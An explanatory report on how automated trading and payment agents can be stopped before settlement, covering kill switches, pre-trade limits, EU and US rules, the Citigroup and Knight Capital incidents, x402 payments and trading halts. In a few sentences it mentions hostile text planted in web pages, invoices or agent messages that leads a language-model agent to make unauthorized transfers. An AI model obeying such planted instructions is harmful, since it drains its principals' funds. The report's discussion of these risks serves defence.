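# Stopping automated financial agents before settlement: how trades and payments can be halted, cancelled or reversed, and where the limits lie

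## What does it mean to interrupt a financial agent before settlement?

An automated financial agent is software that places orders or starts payments without a person approving each one. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, as trading algorithms have done for decades. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to turn a general instruction into specific trades or payments. Either kind can act on a stock exchange, through a bank, or on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by a network of computers.

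People who let software trade or make payments for them will sometimes want to undo what it did. The agent may have misread an invoice, sold the wrong holding, or followed instructions that a fraudster planted on a web page. Whether they can undo the action depends mostly on how far the transaction has gone. A trade or payment passes through several stages before money or securities change hands for good. Different parties can stop it at different stages, and at some stages nobody can.

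### From decision to finality

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the securities version as a chain in which a quote leads to an order, the order to a trade, the trade to a cleared obligation, and the obligation to settlement. Adding the agent's own steps at the start gives seven stages, named here broadly enough to cover payments too.

1. **Decision.** The program or model arrives at an action, such as selling a holding. Nothing has left the agent yet.
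2. **Instruction.** The agent sends an order or a payment message, or signs a blockchain transaction.
3. **Check.** A broker, a bank or a wallet program compares the instruction with its rules and limits, then rejects it or passes it on.
4. **Acceptance or execution.** An exchange matches the order with a counterparty, which makes it a trade. A bank accepts a payment order and carries it out.
5. **Clearing.** Institutions confirm who owes what and net the debts against each other. Often a central counterparty steps in, a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer.
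6. **Settlement.** The money or the securities move, which discharges the obligation.
7. **Finality.** The transfer becomes legally unconditional, and nobody can undo it within the system that made it.

A payment instruction becomes irrevocable when the sender can no longer withdraw it. The stage at which this happens varies, and it may come before finality. The sender may therefore be unable to withdraw a payment that has not yet settled, and so have less time to act than "before settlement" suggests.

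Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund, group the stages of a payment into three layers. In the top layer, an agent turns a person's aims into a structured instruction. In the middle layer, fixed rules decide whether that instruction may proceed. The bottom layer settles approved instructions without reinterpreting them. They offer this as a design to aim for and say that not every existing system works this way. Some of the routes that agents now use have very few rules in the middle layer.

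### Three transactions

Suppose a fund's agent decides to sell 1,000 shares at $50 or better. It sends the order to a broker, whose systems check it against the fund's limits and forward it to an exchange. If nobody is bidding $50, the order waits in the exchange's book, and the fund can still withdraw it. Then a buyer takes 600 shares. Those 600 are now a trade, in which the buyer has rights, while the other 400 are still only an order. If the fund tries to cancel the sale now, it can cancel only the 400. The trade goes on to clearing, and shares and cash typically change hands on a later business day. That is a long time by a computer's standards, but the fund cannot use it to reverse the trade on its own.

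A bank transfer works differently. A manufacturer's agent matches an invoice to a delivery and orders the bank to pay a supplier $20,000. The bank checks the agent's credentials and the account balance, screens for fraud and sanctions, and may hold the payment if something looks wrong. Once the bank accepts the order, the next steps depend on the payment system. Some systems collect many payments and settle only the net amounts between banks. Real-time gross settlement systems settle each payment individually, which leaves almost no clearing stage. The law and the system's rules determine when the manufacturer loses the right to recall the payment.

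The third agent needs a data file that costs ten cents, and it pays with a stablecoin, a blockchain token designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. It uses x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The agent requests the file, and the server replies with a price and payment terms. The agent signs an authorization to transfer the tokens. A separate party, the facilitator, relays the signed authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The token's program then moves the balance, so execution and settlement are a single event with no clearing in between. The payment is final once rewriting that ledger entry becomes impossible or impracticable.

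A wallet can enforce a spending limit before the agent signs, and the facilitator verifies that the authorization is valid. But *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, points out that no review takes place between signature and broadcast. That leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. Unlike in the share sale, where most of the elapsed time comes after execution, nearly all the opportunity to intervene here comes before the signature.

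### Five acts that go by the name of stopping

Stopping an agent can mean any of five actions, which differ in who can take them and what they leave unaffected.

The most literal way to interrupt an agent is to stop the agent itself. Its owner ends the process, takes away its credentials or uses a kill switch, a control that prevents new orders and in some designs also cancels those not yet executed. Switching off the software does not by itself stop messages it has already sent. Suppose the owner of the data-buying agent notices it buying the same file repeatedly and shuts it down one second after it signs the latest payment authorization. The payment still goes through, because the facilitator already has the signed authorization and needs nothing more from the agent, not even the network fee.

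The fund has the same problem with its 400 unsold shares. The sell order stays in the exchange's book after the agent is shut down, and a buyer may fill it an hour later. Shutting down the agent without cancelling the order could even make things worse, because the agent can no longer reprice or withdraw the order as the market moves.

Withdrawing an instruction is therefore a separate step from stopping the agent that sent it. The fund's cancellation has to reach the exchange before a buyer's order does. The manufacturer can withdraw its payment order only until the order becomes irrevocable.

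An exchange or a regulator can also halt trading in one security or in the whole market. A halt affects every participant at once, including agents that nobody has yet identified as faulty. It does not undo the sale of the 600 shares. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails of this type to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for simulation research and did not announce a plan for such guardrails.

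To void a trade, the exchange cancels a match that has already happened, under its own rules and before settlement. The seller cannot void the trade at will because that would undo the purchase of the buyer, who acted in good faith and may have resold the 600 shares within seconds.

After settlement, only recovery is possible. The original transfer stands, and a second transfer in the opposite direction, called a reversal, undoes its economic effect. The recipient may agree to the reversal, a card network's dispute rules may provide for it, or a court may order it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which presents research with the data firm Artemis, notes that dispute windows and evidence rules assume human speed and, usually, one clear order. Where agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong. Visa has a commercial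 interest in the card system's dispute rules, but the difficulty is real. If the first recipient has already paid a second, and the second a third, the payer has to decide whom to pursue.

### Fixed rules and language models

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition of a financial agent than the one above in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce. The agent must run on a language model, hold assets or payment credentials, and plan and execute transactions without approval of each one. They class bots with fixed rules as "programmatic traders" and tools that wait for a human to confirm as "co-pilot systems". They also grade autonomy in four levels. At the first, software only advises. At the second, it handles pre-approved types of transaction. At the third, it works within a policy under periodic review, and at the fourth, it manages a whole portfolio given only high-level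 goals.

How well anyone can predict an agent's actions depends heavily on its technology. Suppose an algorithm sells a share whenever the price falls 5% below what the fund paid. Someone with the code can run it on last year's prices, or on an invented crash, and see exactly which orders it places. It may still cause surprises, through a bug or its effect on other algorithms, but the same inputs and starting state produce the same order. A language model samples from a range of probable continuations, so identical prompts can yield different results, as Davidovic and Tourpe explain. Operators can reduce this variability, but Davidovic and Tourpe argue that doing so does not make the model's decisions rule-bound in the way that authorizing a payment requires.

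The inputs are also far harder to list. A language-model agent may read invoices, web pages and messages from other agents, and Mao and colleagues trace how hostile text in these sources can lead to an unauthorized transfer. A firm cannot list every sentence that might make its agent pay, but it can limit amounts and recipients, because these appear in the payment instruction regardless of the agent's reasoning.

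Once an agent has sent an instruction, the type of agent makes no difference to settlement. An exchange matches a valid sell order the same way whichever program wrote it. Hodge observes that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave the same record on a blockchain. The long experience of stopping trading algorithms is therefore useful evidence about newer agents, at least for what happens after the instruction is sent.

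People disagree about how new the rest of the problem is. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 event at which several participants leaned toward seeing agent payments as an evolution, reasoning that the law had already coped with automated trading. Others thought that broad discretion makes agent payments different. Their examples ranged from "if I board a train, pay for it" to "find me the best price". The first is close to a fixed rule even if a language model carries it out, so the scope of the agent's authority probably matters as much as the technology.

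### How much agents already execute

In trading, autonomous AI still seems to do mostly preparatory work. Breeden said on 30 June 2026 that trading firms mainly used it for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Gong cites 2024 survey figures from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. They show that 75% of the financial firms surveyed used AI and 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making, but few uses were fully autonomous. These findings don't cover older fixed-rule algorithms, which do place orders.

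According to Breeden, consumers mostly took recommendations from agents and then made the payments themselves. OpenAI had tried to change this with Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. It reached its first merchants in September 2025, and OpenAI pulled back from it in March 2026. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* reports that people researched products in the chat but did not buy them there. A Walmart executive said the conversion rate for items sold through Instant Checkout was a third of the rate for items that required clicking out to a website. Buyers still confirmed each Instant Checkout purchase, so its failure is weak evidence of whether people would trust an agent to buy alone.

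OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of paying US subscribers. The user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. A person must therefore approve the agent's decision before it sends the instruction, which makes the product a co-pilot in Mao and colleagues' terms. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects to eventually let users delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period.

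Unattended execution already happens in payments between software programs, and those made through x402 are publicly recorded. Participants in the June roundtable heard that the protocol had carried over 150 million transactions, but that volume had since fallen significantly, which raised the suspicion that incentives had inflated the early numbers. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, reports a newer count by the analysis firm Chainalysis for Base, the blockchain with the most x402 activity. The published totals differ in period, coverage and exclusions.

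| Count | Period | Blockchains | Transactions | Value | Exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Identified wash and test activity |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | None |
| Ling and colleagues | Same | Solana (coarser method) | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | None |
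| Hodge | From May 2025; published September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | None |
| Ishtiaque, reporting Chainalysis | To the end of September 2026 | Base | About 138.5 million | Not given | Not given |

The two counts for Base differ by less than 2 million, although the later one covers 14 more weeks. Ling and colleagues' total averages nearly half a million transactions a day. The methods may well differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the roundtable's report of a sharp fall.

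Most of the activity was probably never commerce. Ling and colleagues traced the money on Base and found that in 21% of transactions, a wallet paid itself or the funds circulated in a closed loop. In another 64%, the funds stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. The researchers do not call this second group fake, since some of it may be a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. Because facilitators cover the network fees, the researchers estimate that the fees for reproducing the entire transaction count would total about $356,000. They could trace only $188,000 to a service they could name, and at most $20.3 million could not be proven to be manufactured.

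Hodge began with the $52.7 million and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from AI agents. The tests assume that an agent pays varying amounts, so they would miss one that buys the same service at the same price all day, and Hodge concedes that the result may be too low. Even so, the sums are tiny relative to the number of transactions. This makes bad payments hard to catch, because x402 payments are too small to reach nearly any value threshold for review and so numerous that they exceed nearly every threshold for transaction count.

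## How can a firm stop its own trading algorithm?

Trading firms have had to stop faulty software for decades, and regulators have reconstructed some of the failures almost minute by minute. A firm can check an order before sending it, when blocking it does little harm. It can also intervene while an algorithm is working through the order or while the order is waiting at an exchange. Neither control can undo a trade that has already executed.

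### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The first limits on an order are in the software where a trader or a program enters it. If the order exceeds a soft block, the software shows a warning that the user can dismiss. If it exceeds a hard block, the software refuses the order and the user cannot override the refusal. A fund that usually sells shares in lots of $50,000 might set a soft block at $200,000 and a hard block at $1 million. The software would then show a warning for an order of $500,000 and refuse an order of $5 million. If no person is at the screen, a soft block has no effect unless the agent has been programmed to stop or call for help when it receives the warning.

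The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, lists the limits that a firm must apply to its algorithmic trading. The UK kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, such as an offer to sell a $50 share for $5. Maximum values and volumes block orders that are unusually large in money or number of shares. Message limits cap how many new orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends. Because cancellations count towards the message limit, a firm has to design it so that it cannot block the messages that would stop a runaway algorithm.

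An algorithm that keeps repeating an ordinary order can stay within every price and size limit. RTS 6 therefore also requires an execution throttle, which counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the throttle disables the system until a designated staff member turns it back on.

Splitting orders creates a similar gap. Firms usually break a large order, the parent, into many small child orders to avoid moving the price. Suppose a $1 million parent order should produce 100 child orders of $10,000. If the algorithm miscounts and sends 1,000, each one is within a $1 million per-order limit even though the total is $10 million. To catch the mistake, the firm has to keep a running total of the child orders and compare it with the size of the parent.

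### Controls on live orders

Once an algorithm is working through an order, the firm can suspend it by hand or automatically. Typical triggers are a sharp price move since the order arrived and an unusual rate of messages. Suspension prevents further trades but leaves the order in the firm's system, where staff can release it.

Under RTS 6, a firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the venues where it trades. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It needs that record to stop one faulty algorithm without cancelling everyone else's orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its answer *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided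 that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

The cancellations still have to reach the exchange. Many exchanges accept a mass cancellation, a single request to remove all of a firm's waiting orders or a chosen group of them. This is quicker than sending thousands of separate requests, and it can work even if the firm has lost track of its orders. A companion standard from the European Commission requires trading venues to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so.

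Mass cancellation removes only the orders waiting at that moment. If the algorithm is still running, it can send new ones a fraction of a second later, so the firm needs to block new orders first and then cancel the old ones.

After a crash or a network failure, the firm may be unable to send any requests, so many exchanges offer automatic cancellation. The firm's and the exchange's computers swap short signals at regular intervals, and if the firm's signals stop, the exchange cancels the firm's orders. Settings differ, and orders meant to stay open for several days often remain. Automatic cancellation does not stop a faulty algorithm that is still connected, because the signals continue.

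### What the US and EU rules require

The main US rule on these controls is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue, including those that let customers trade through them (*§ 240.15c3–5*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before entry | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates | Price collars, maximum values and volumes, message limits, execution throttles |
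| Kill switch | Not named | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |
| Who controls it | The broker has direct and exclusive control of its financial limits | The firm; compliance staff must have the switch or constant direct contact with someone who does |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of executed trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk function both watch in real time |
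| Alerts | No deadline in seconds | Within five seconds of the event |
| Shutdown | No procedure laid down | Must not create disorderly trading; annual test of the arrangements |
| Review | Annual, with certification by the chief executive | Annual self-assessment and validation |

The requirement about compliance staff in Article 2 of the European Commission's standard means that someone outside the trading desk must always be able to have the switch used, even if the trader objects.

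Because American rules require a broker to have exclusive control of its risk limits, an agent that trades through a broker faces a second set of limits that neither it nor its owner can loosen. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use risk tools supplied by an exchange, but it must control them itself and cannot rely only on the exchange's assurance that they work. Automated checks are compulsory whenever any electronic system helps to execute the order.

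The five-second deadline in RTS 6 applies only to the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner" and start remedial action as soon as possible, but RTS 6 sets no specific time limit for these steps. A firm can therefore meet the deadline and still trade for many minutes after the alert appears.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker had nearly every kind of control described above when one of its traders made a typing error. Two UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million and described the incident in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

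A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool that normally helped build such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly. The form accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket worth $444 billion.

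The trader did check the total, but a price feed had failed and the system had substituted a price of minus one. The field the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which seemed right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft block applied to any basket above $100 million, but because of the missing price, its warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and the trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling. The trader then accepted a second pop-up that showed a total of about $196 billion.

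The FCA traces how much of the basket each control caught:

| Point in the process | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the next system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
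| Sold before cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

(The values do not subtract exactly near the end, in the FCA's account as here.)

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but they applied to each share separately. An order for a single company's shares could pass if it was below $2 billion and 200 million shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. The FCA concludes that this control would have stopped the entire basket.

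For reasons unrelated to safety, the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day according to the usual volume of trading. This probably limited the damage more than anything else did, because only a small part of each order went to market at a time. Automatic suspensions, mostly triggered by the rate of messages, also helped. Another control, which suspended an order if the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% in March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the COVID pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since.

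Human monitoring failed almost completely. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. Within six seconds of the algorithm's start at 08:56:40, the system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders. The covering desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the newswires for a cause, and did not escalate them. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the selling had stopped, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

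The trader found the error by chance at 09:07, while checking on a risk screen that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that gained when shares rose. Instead it showed a rapidly growing position of $800 million that gained when they fell. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK had dropped just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the algorithm's start.

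Within two weeks, the firm had cut the limit for a single share to $250 million and returned the price-move threshold to 5%. It had also added hard blocks on orders that were too large relative to normal trading volume and on any basket above $4 billion. The basket limit is still almost 70 times the size of the intended trade, so only one of the other limits could stop a mistaken $3 billion basket.

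### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Citigroup's staff were slow to notice the problem but then stopped it within minutes. At Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, senior staff saw signs of trouble when the market opened, but the trading continued for about 45 minutes. This account of Knight comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

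Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders and routed them to exchanges. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders now activated the old function there. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to exchanges without limit.

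From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened and could not stop new trades. It did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

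Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and repair the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg, which was also present on those servers.

Knight's staff had no written procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC does not explain why they left it connected. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers whose orders were being handled correctly, which is a real drawback when the cause of the fault is still unknown, but a firm can stop trading without knowing the cause. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 for each customer order. A program that compared the orders leaving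 the router with those entering it could have exposed the fault almost immediately, but the SEC notes that Knight had no such program. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. As at Citigroup, a relevant control existed in one part of the business but not where it was needed.

### How exposure grows before a stop takes effect

A simple formula shows where the two firms lost time:

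**exposure = trading rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)**

Exposure here means the value of the unwanted trades or positions that build up before the stop. The detection period runs from the first bad trade until a person or program recognizes a problem. The decision period runs from then until that person or program orders a stop, and the last period ends when trading stops. The formula assumes a constant rate, so it gives averages for real cases.

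Citigroup's algorithm sold $1.4 billion in 13 minutes and 50 seconds, an average of about $1.7 million per second. Detection took 10 minutes and 20 seconds, which at that rate accounts for about $1.05 billion of the sales. The other $350 million or so was sold in the remaining 3 minutes and 30 seconds, which covered both finding the error and the repeated attempts to cancel. The regulators give no separate times for these two steps. The split in sales may have been more even, because if the $800 million on the trader's screen at 09:07 was all mistaken sales, the remaining $600 million was sold in the last three and a half minutes.

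The alerts had arrived within six seconds. If the covering desk had taken another minute to order a stop and the cancellation had taken ten seconds, Citigroup would have sold about $130 million, less than a tenth of the actual amount. If the firm had relied on the email sent at 09:31, it would have sold about $3.5 billion, at the average rate, before anyone read it.

Knight ended with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. This total exposure of $6.65 billion built up over 45 minutes, at an average of about $2.5 million per second. Nearly all of that time passed after senior staff had seen the positions growing. At the average rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left positions of about $740 million. The real figure would probably have been lower, since the rate likely rose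 when Power Peg became active on more servers.

Each control described earlier reduces a different part of the formula. Message limits lower the rate, alerts shorten detection, a rule agreed in advance about when to disconnect shortens the decision, and a tested kill switch shortens the last step. A hard cap on total exposure holds however long people take to respond. At Knight's average rate, the positions would have passed the unused $2 million limit in less than a second.

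A firm could remove the decision time by making every stop automatic, but it would then have to accept false alarms. Citigroup's staff tripled their price-move threshold because the market had become more volatile and a 5% move was no longer strong evidence of an error. Two years later, the higher threshold made the control nearly useless. Faster agents make this choice harder. At ten times Citigroup's rate of selling, the firm would have needed to detect the error and stop within 83 seconds just to keep its sales to $1.4 billion.

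### What a stop leaves behind

Even when a kill switch works as designed, cancelling orders leaves the firm with whatever position it has at that moment, which may be riskier than the position it started with or the one it planned to reach. Suppose an algorithm is buying $10 million of shares while selling $10 million of index futures, so that a general fall in the market would cost the firm nothing overall. Someone uses the kill switch when the algorithm has bought $8 million of shares but sold only $3 million of futures. The firm now has $5 million of unprotected shares, and a 4% fall in the market would cost it $200,000.

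Citigroup had a real case of this kind in May 2018, four years before the $444 billion basket. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trading desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase at first. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had ended. With no sale to offset it, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

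In 2022, a Citigroup trader mistakenly entered too large an order to sell a basket of shares as a hedge. By the time the trader cancelled it, Citigroup had sold 24 times the intended amount, and cancelling did not reverse the excess sales. A firm in this position can buy the shares back quickly and push up the price it pays, or buy slowly and risk the price rising in the meantime.

Knight was left with long positions of $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion, but these were in different companies' shares and offered little protection against each other. Knight's own trading had also distorted the prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The exchanges voided trades in only a handful of stocks, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million on the positions. The loss left it with less capital than a broker needs to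 operate safely.

The European Commission's standard RTS 6 requires a firm to have a policy on when to use the kill switch and a separate plan for managing the orders and positions left over. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. For a hedged strategy, that could mean letting the algorithm complete the protective half of its trades before it stops, or having a person ready to complete them by hand. A kill switch that only cancels everything is safest for an agent whose trades do not depend on each other.

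### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly organizational. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. At some firms, the simulated tests of algorithms did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions.

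According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the regulator required two of the firms to give attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make progress. The review relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Its published findings don't include measurements of how quickly any firm could cancel its live orders, so they are better evidence about the checks before an order is sent than about the ability to stop one afterwards.

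EU supervisors carried out a joint review in 2024, prompted by the crash in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's error had caused. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practice varied and was not always robust. The briefing is not binding, though several of its recommendations would have mattered in the two cases above. ESMA suggests that a trader should have to take a deliberate step, such as retyping the order details, to dismiss a soft block. It also suggests that repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff, and that firms should apply limits to both parent and child orders and check the running total.

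The briefing also states that the rules apply even when a person approves each order, if an algorithm set the order's price, size or timing. ESMA says some firms now use generative AI and other advanced techniques to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. When firms set their limits, ESMA expects them to consider whether those signals come from a deterministic system. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

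A firm that buys or rents its algorithm remains responsible for it. ESMA advises that the contract should let the firm suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help. The same issue arises when an agent depends on a language model run by another company. The firm can best address it by putting the kill switch in its own order system, where it works whatever the model or its supplier does.

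## What do trading halts stop, and what do they leave running?

A kill switch works only if someone at the firm, or a program the firm has set up, triggers it. A trading halt does not depend on the firm, and halts called circuit breakers start automatically when prices move too far or too fast. But a fault that ruins one firm may barely move the market. On the day Knight Capital's router ran out of control, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, closed only 0.3% lower.

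### How the halts work

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have used the present thresholds since 2013. Only a fall in the S&P 500 from its previous close can trigger them. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading in all listed shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 7,000 on Monday, the thresholds on Tuesday would be 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. until the 4:00 close.

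Individual companies' shares have a separate rule, the "limit up-limit down" plan, which followed the flash crash of May 2010. It bars US venues from trading a share outside a set band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares above $3, the band is 5% either way. Bands are wider for smaller companies and cheaper shares, and some double near the close.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the last five minutes, so the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. A faulty agent sends an order to sell 20,000 shares at $45 or better. Buyers take 5,000 shares at prices from $49.90 down to $48, and another 3,000 at $47.50. The next buyer is bidding $46, which is below the band, so the exchange cannot match the two orders and holds the remaining 12,000 shares as an offer at $47.50.

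The lowest offer now equals the bottom of the band, which starts a 15-second countdown. If buyers take the 12,000 shares in that time, or the agent's owner cancels the order, trading continues. Otherwise the share's home exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes, which applies to every US venue. The exchange then reopens trading in the share with an auction, but the pause does not reverse the earlier sales of 8,000 shares.

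Because the band follows the recent average, it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. If a badly programmed agent pushed a share down by 0.5% a minute, the price would stay within about 3% of the reference price, inside a 5% band. After an hour the share would have lost 26%, although a human trader would probably have noticed the fall long before then. Citigroup's algorithm spread its sales over time in this way in 2022.

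Europe has no equivalent of the 7% market-wide halt. EU law requires each trading venue to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move, but lets the venue set the thresholds. Most use volatility auctions. If the next trade would be too far from the last price or the last auction price, the venue blocks the trade, collects orders for a few minutes, and then matches as many as possible at one price. The auction often ends at a random moment so nobody can time an order for the last instant.

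| | US market-wide halt | US price band | European volatility auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the price with | The S&P 500's previous close | The share's five-minute average | The last trade and the last auction |
| Threshold | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 5% either way for most large companies | Set by the venue |
| Effect | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | 15-second countdown, then at least five minutes | Usually a few minutes of auction |
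| Reach | All US-listed shares | One share on all US venues | One share on one venue |

### What carries on during a halt

Halts stop executions, but orders generally stay in the exchange's book. Owners can usually cancel or change them during the pause, and the rest go into the reopening auction. The chance to cancel is the most useful feature of a halt for a firm with a faulty agent, because exposure in the affected shares stops growing while staff look for the fault and withdraw the agent's orders. If staff don't withdraw the agent's sell orders in time, those orders will still be in the book when the market reopens, along with any the agent has added during the halt.

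Trades made before the halt clear and settle as usual. Clearing houses still demand collateral from firms whose positions have lost value. Those firms cannot raise the cash by selling the halted shares, so they may have to sell other assets.

The type of halt determines what else traders can sell. In a US market-wide halt, the options exchanges and futures on the S&P 500 also stop trading. A pause in one share normally stops trading in its options, while index futures and funds that hold the share keep trading. In either case, trading continues on foreign exchanges and in currencies and cryptocurrencies. A European volatility auction does not stop other venues from trading the same share, although national regulators can coordinate a wider halt. An agent with access to several markets may therefore respond to a halt in one by trading more in the others.

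*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models a main market and a smaller satellite market. In the model, traders who fear a halt move to the satellite, and price swings become smaller on the main market and larger on the satellite. Someone who watched only the main market would conclude that the circuit breaker had calmed trading.

### The gap overnight

Trading hours in the US are getting longer. In November 2024, the SEC approved a plan by the exchange 24X to trade 23 hours each weekday, and in February 2025 it approved NYSE Arca's plan for 22 hours. Nasdaq applied in December 2025 to trade for 23 hours and aimed to begin in the second half of 2026.

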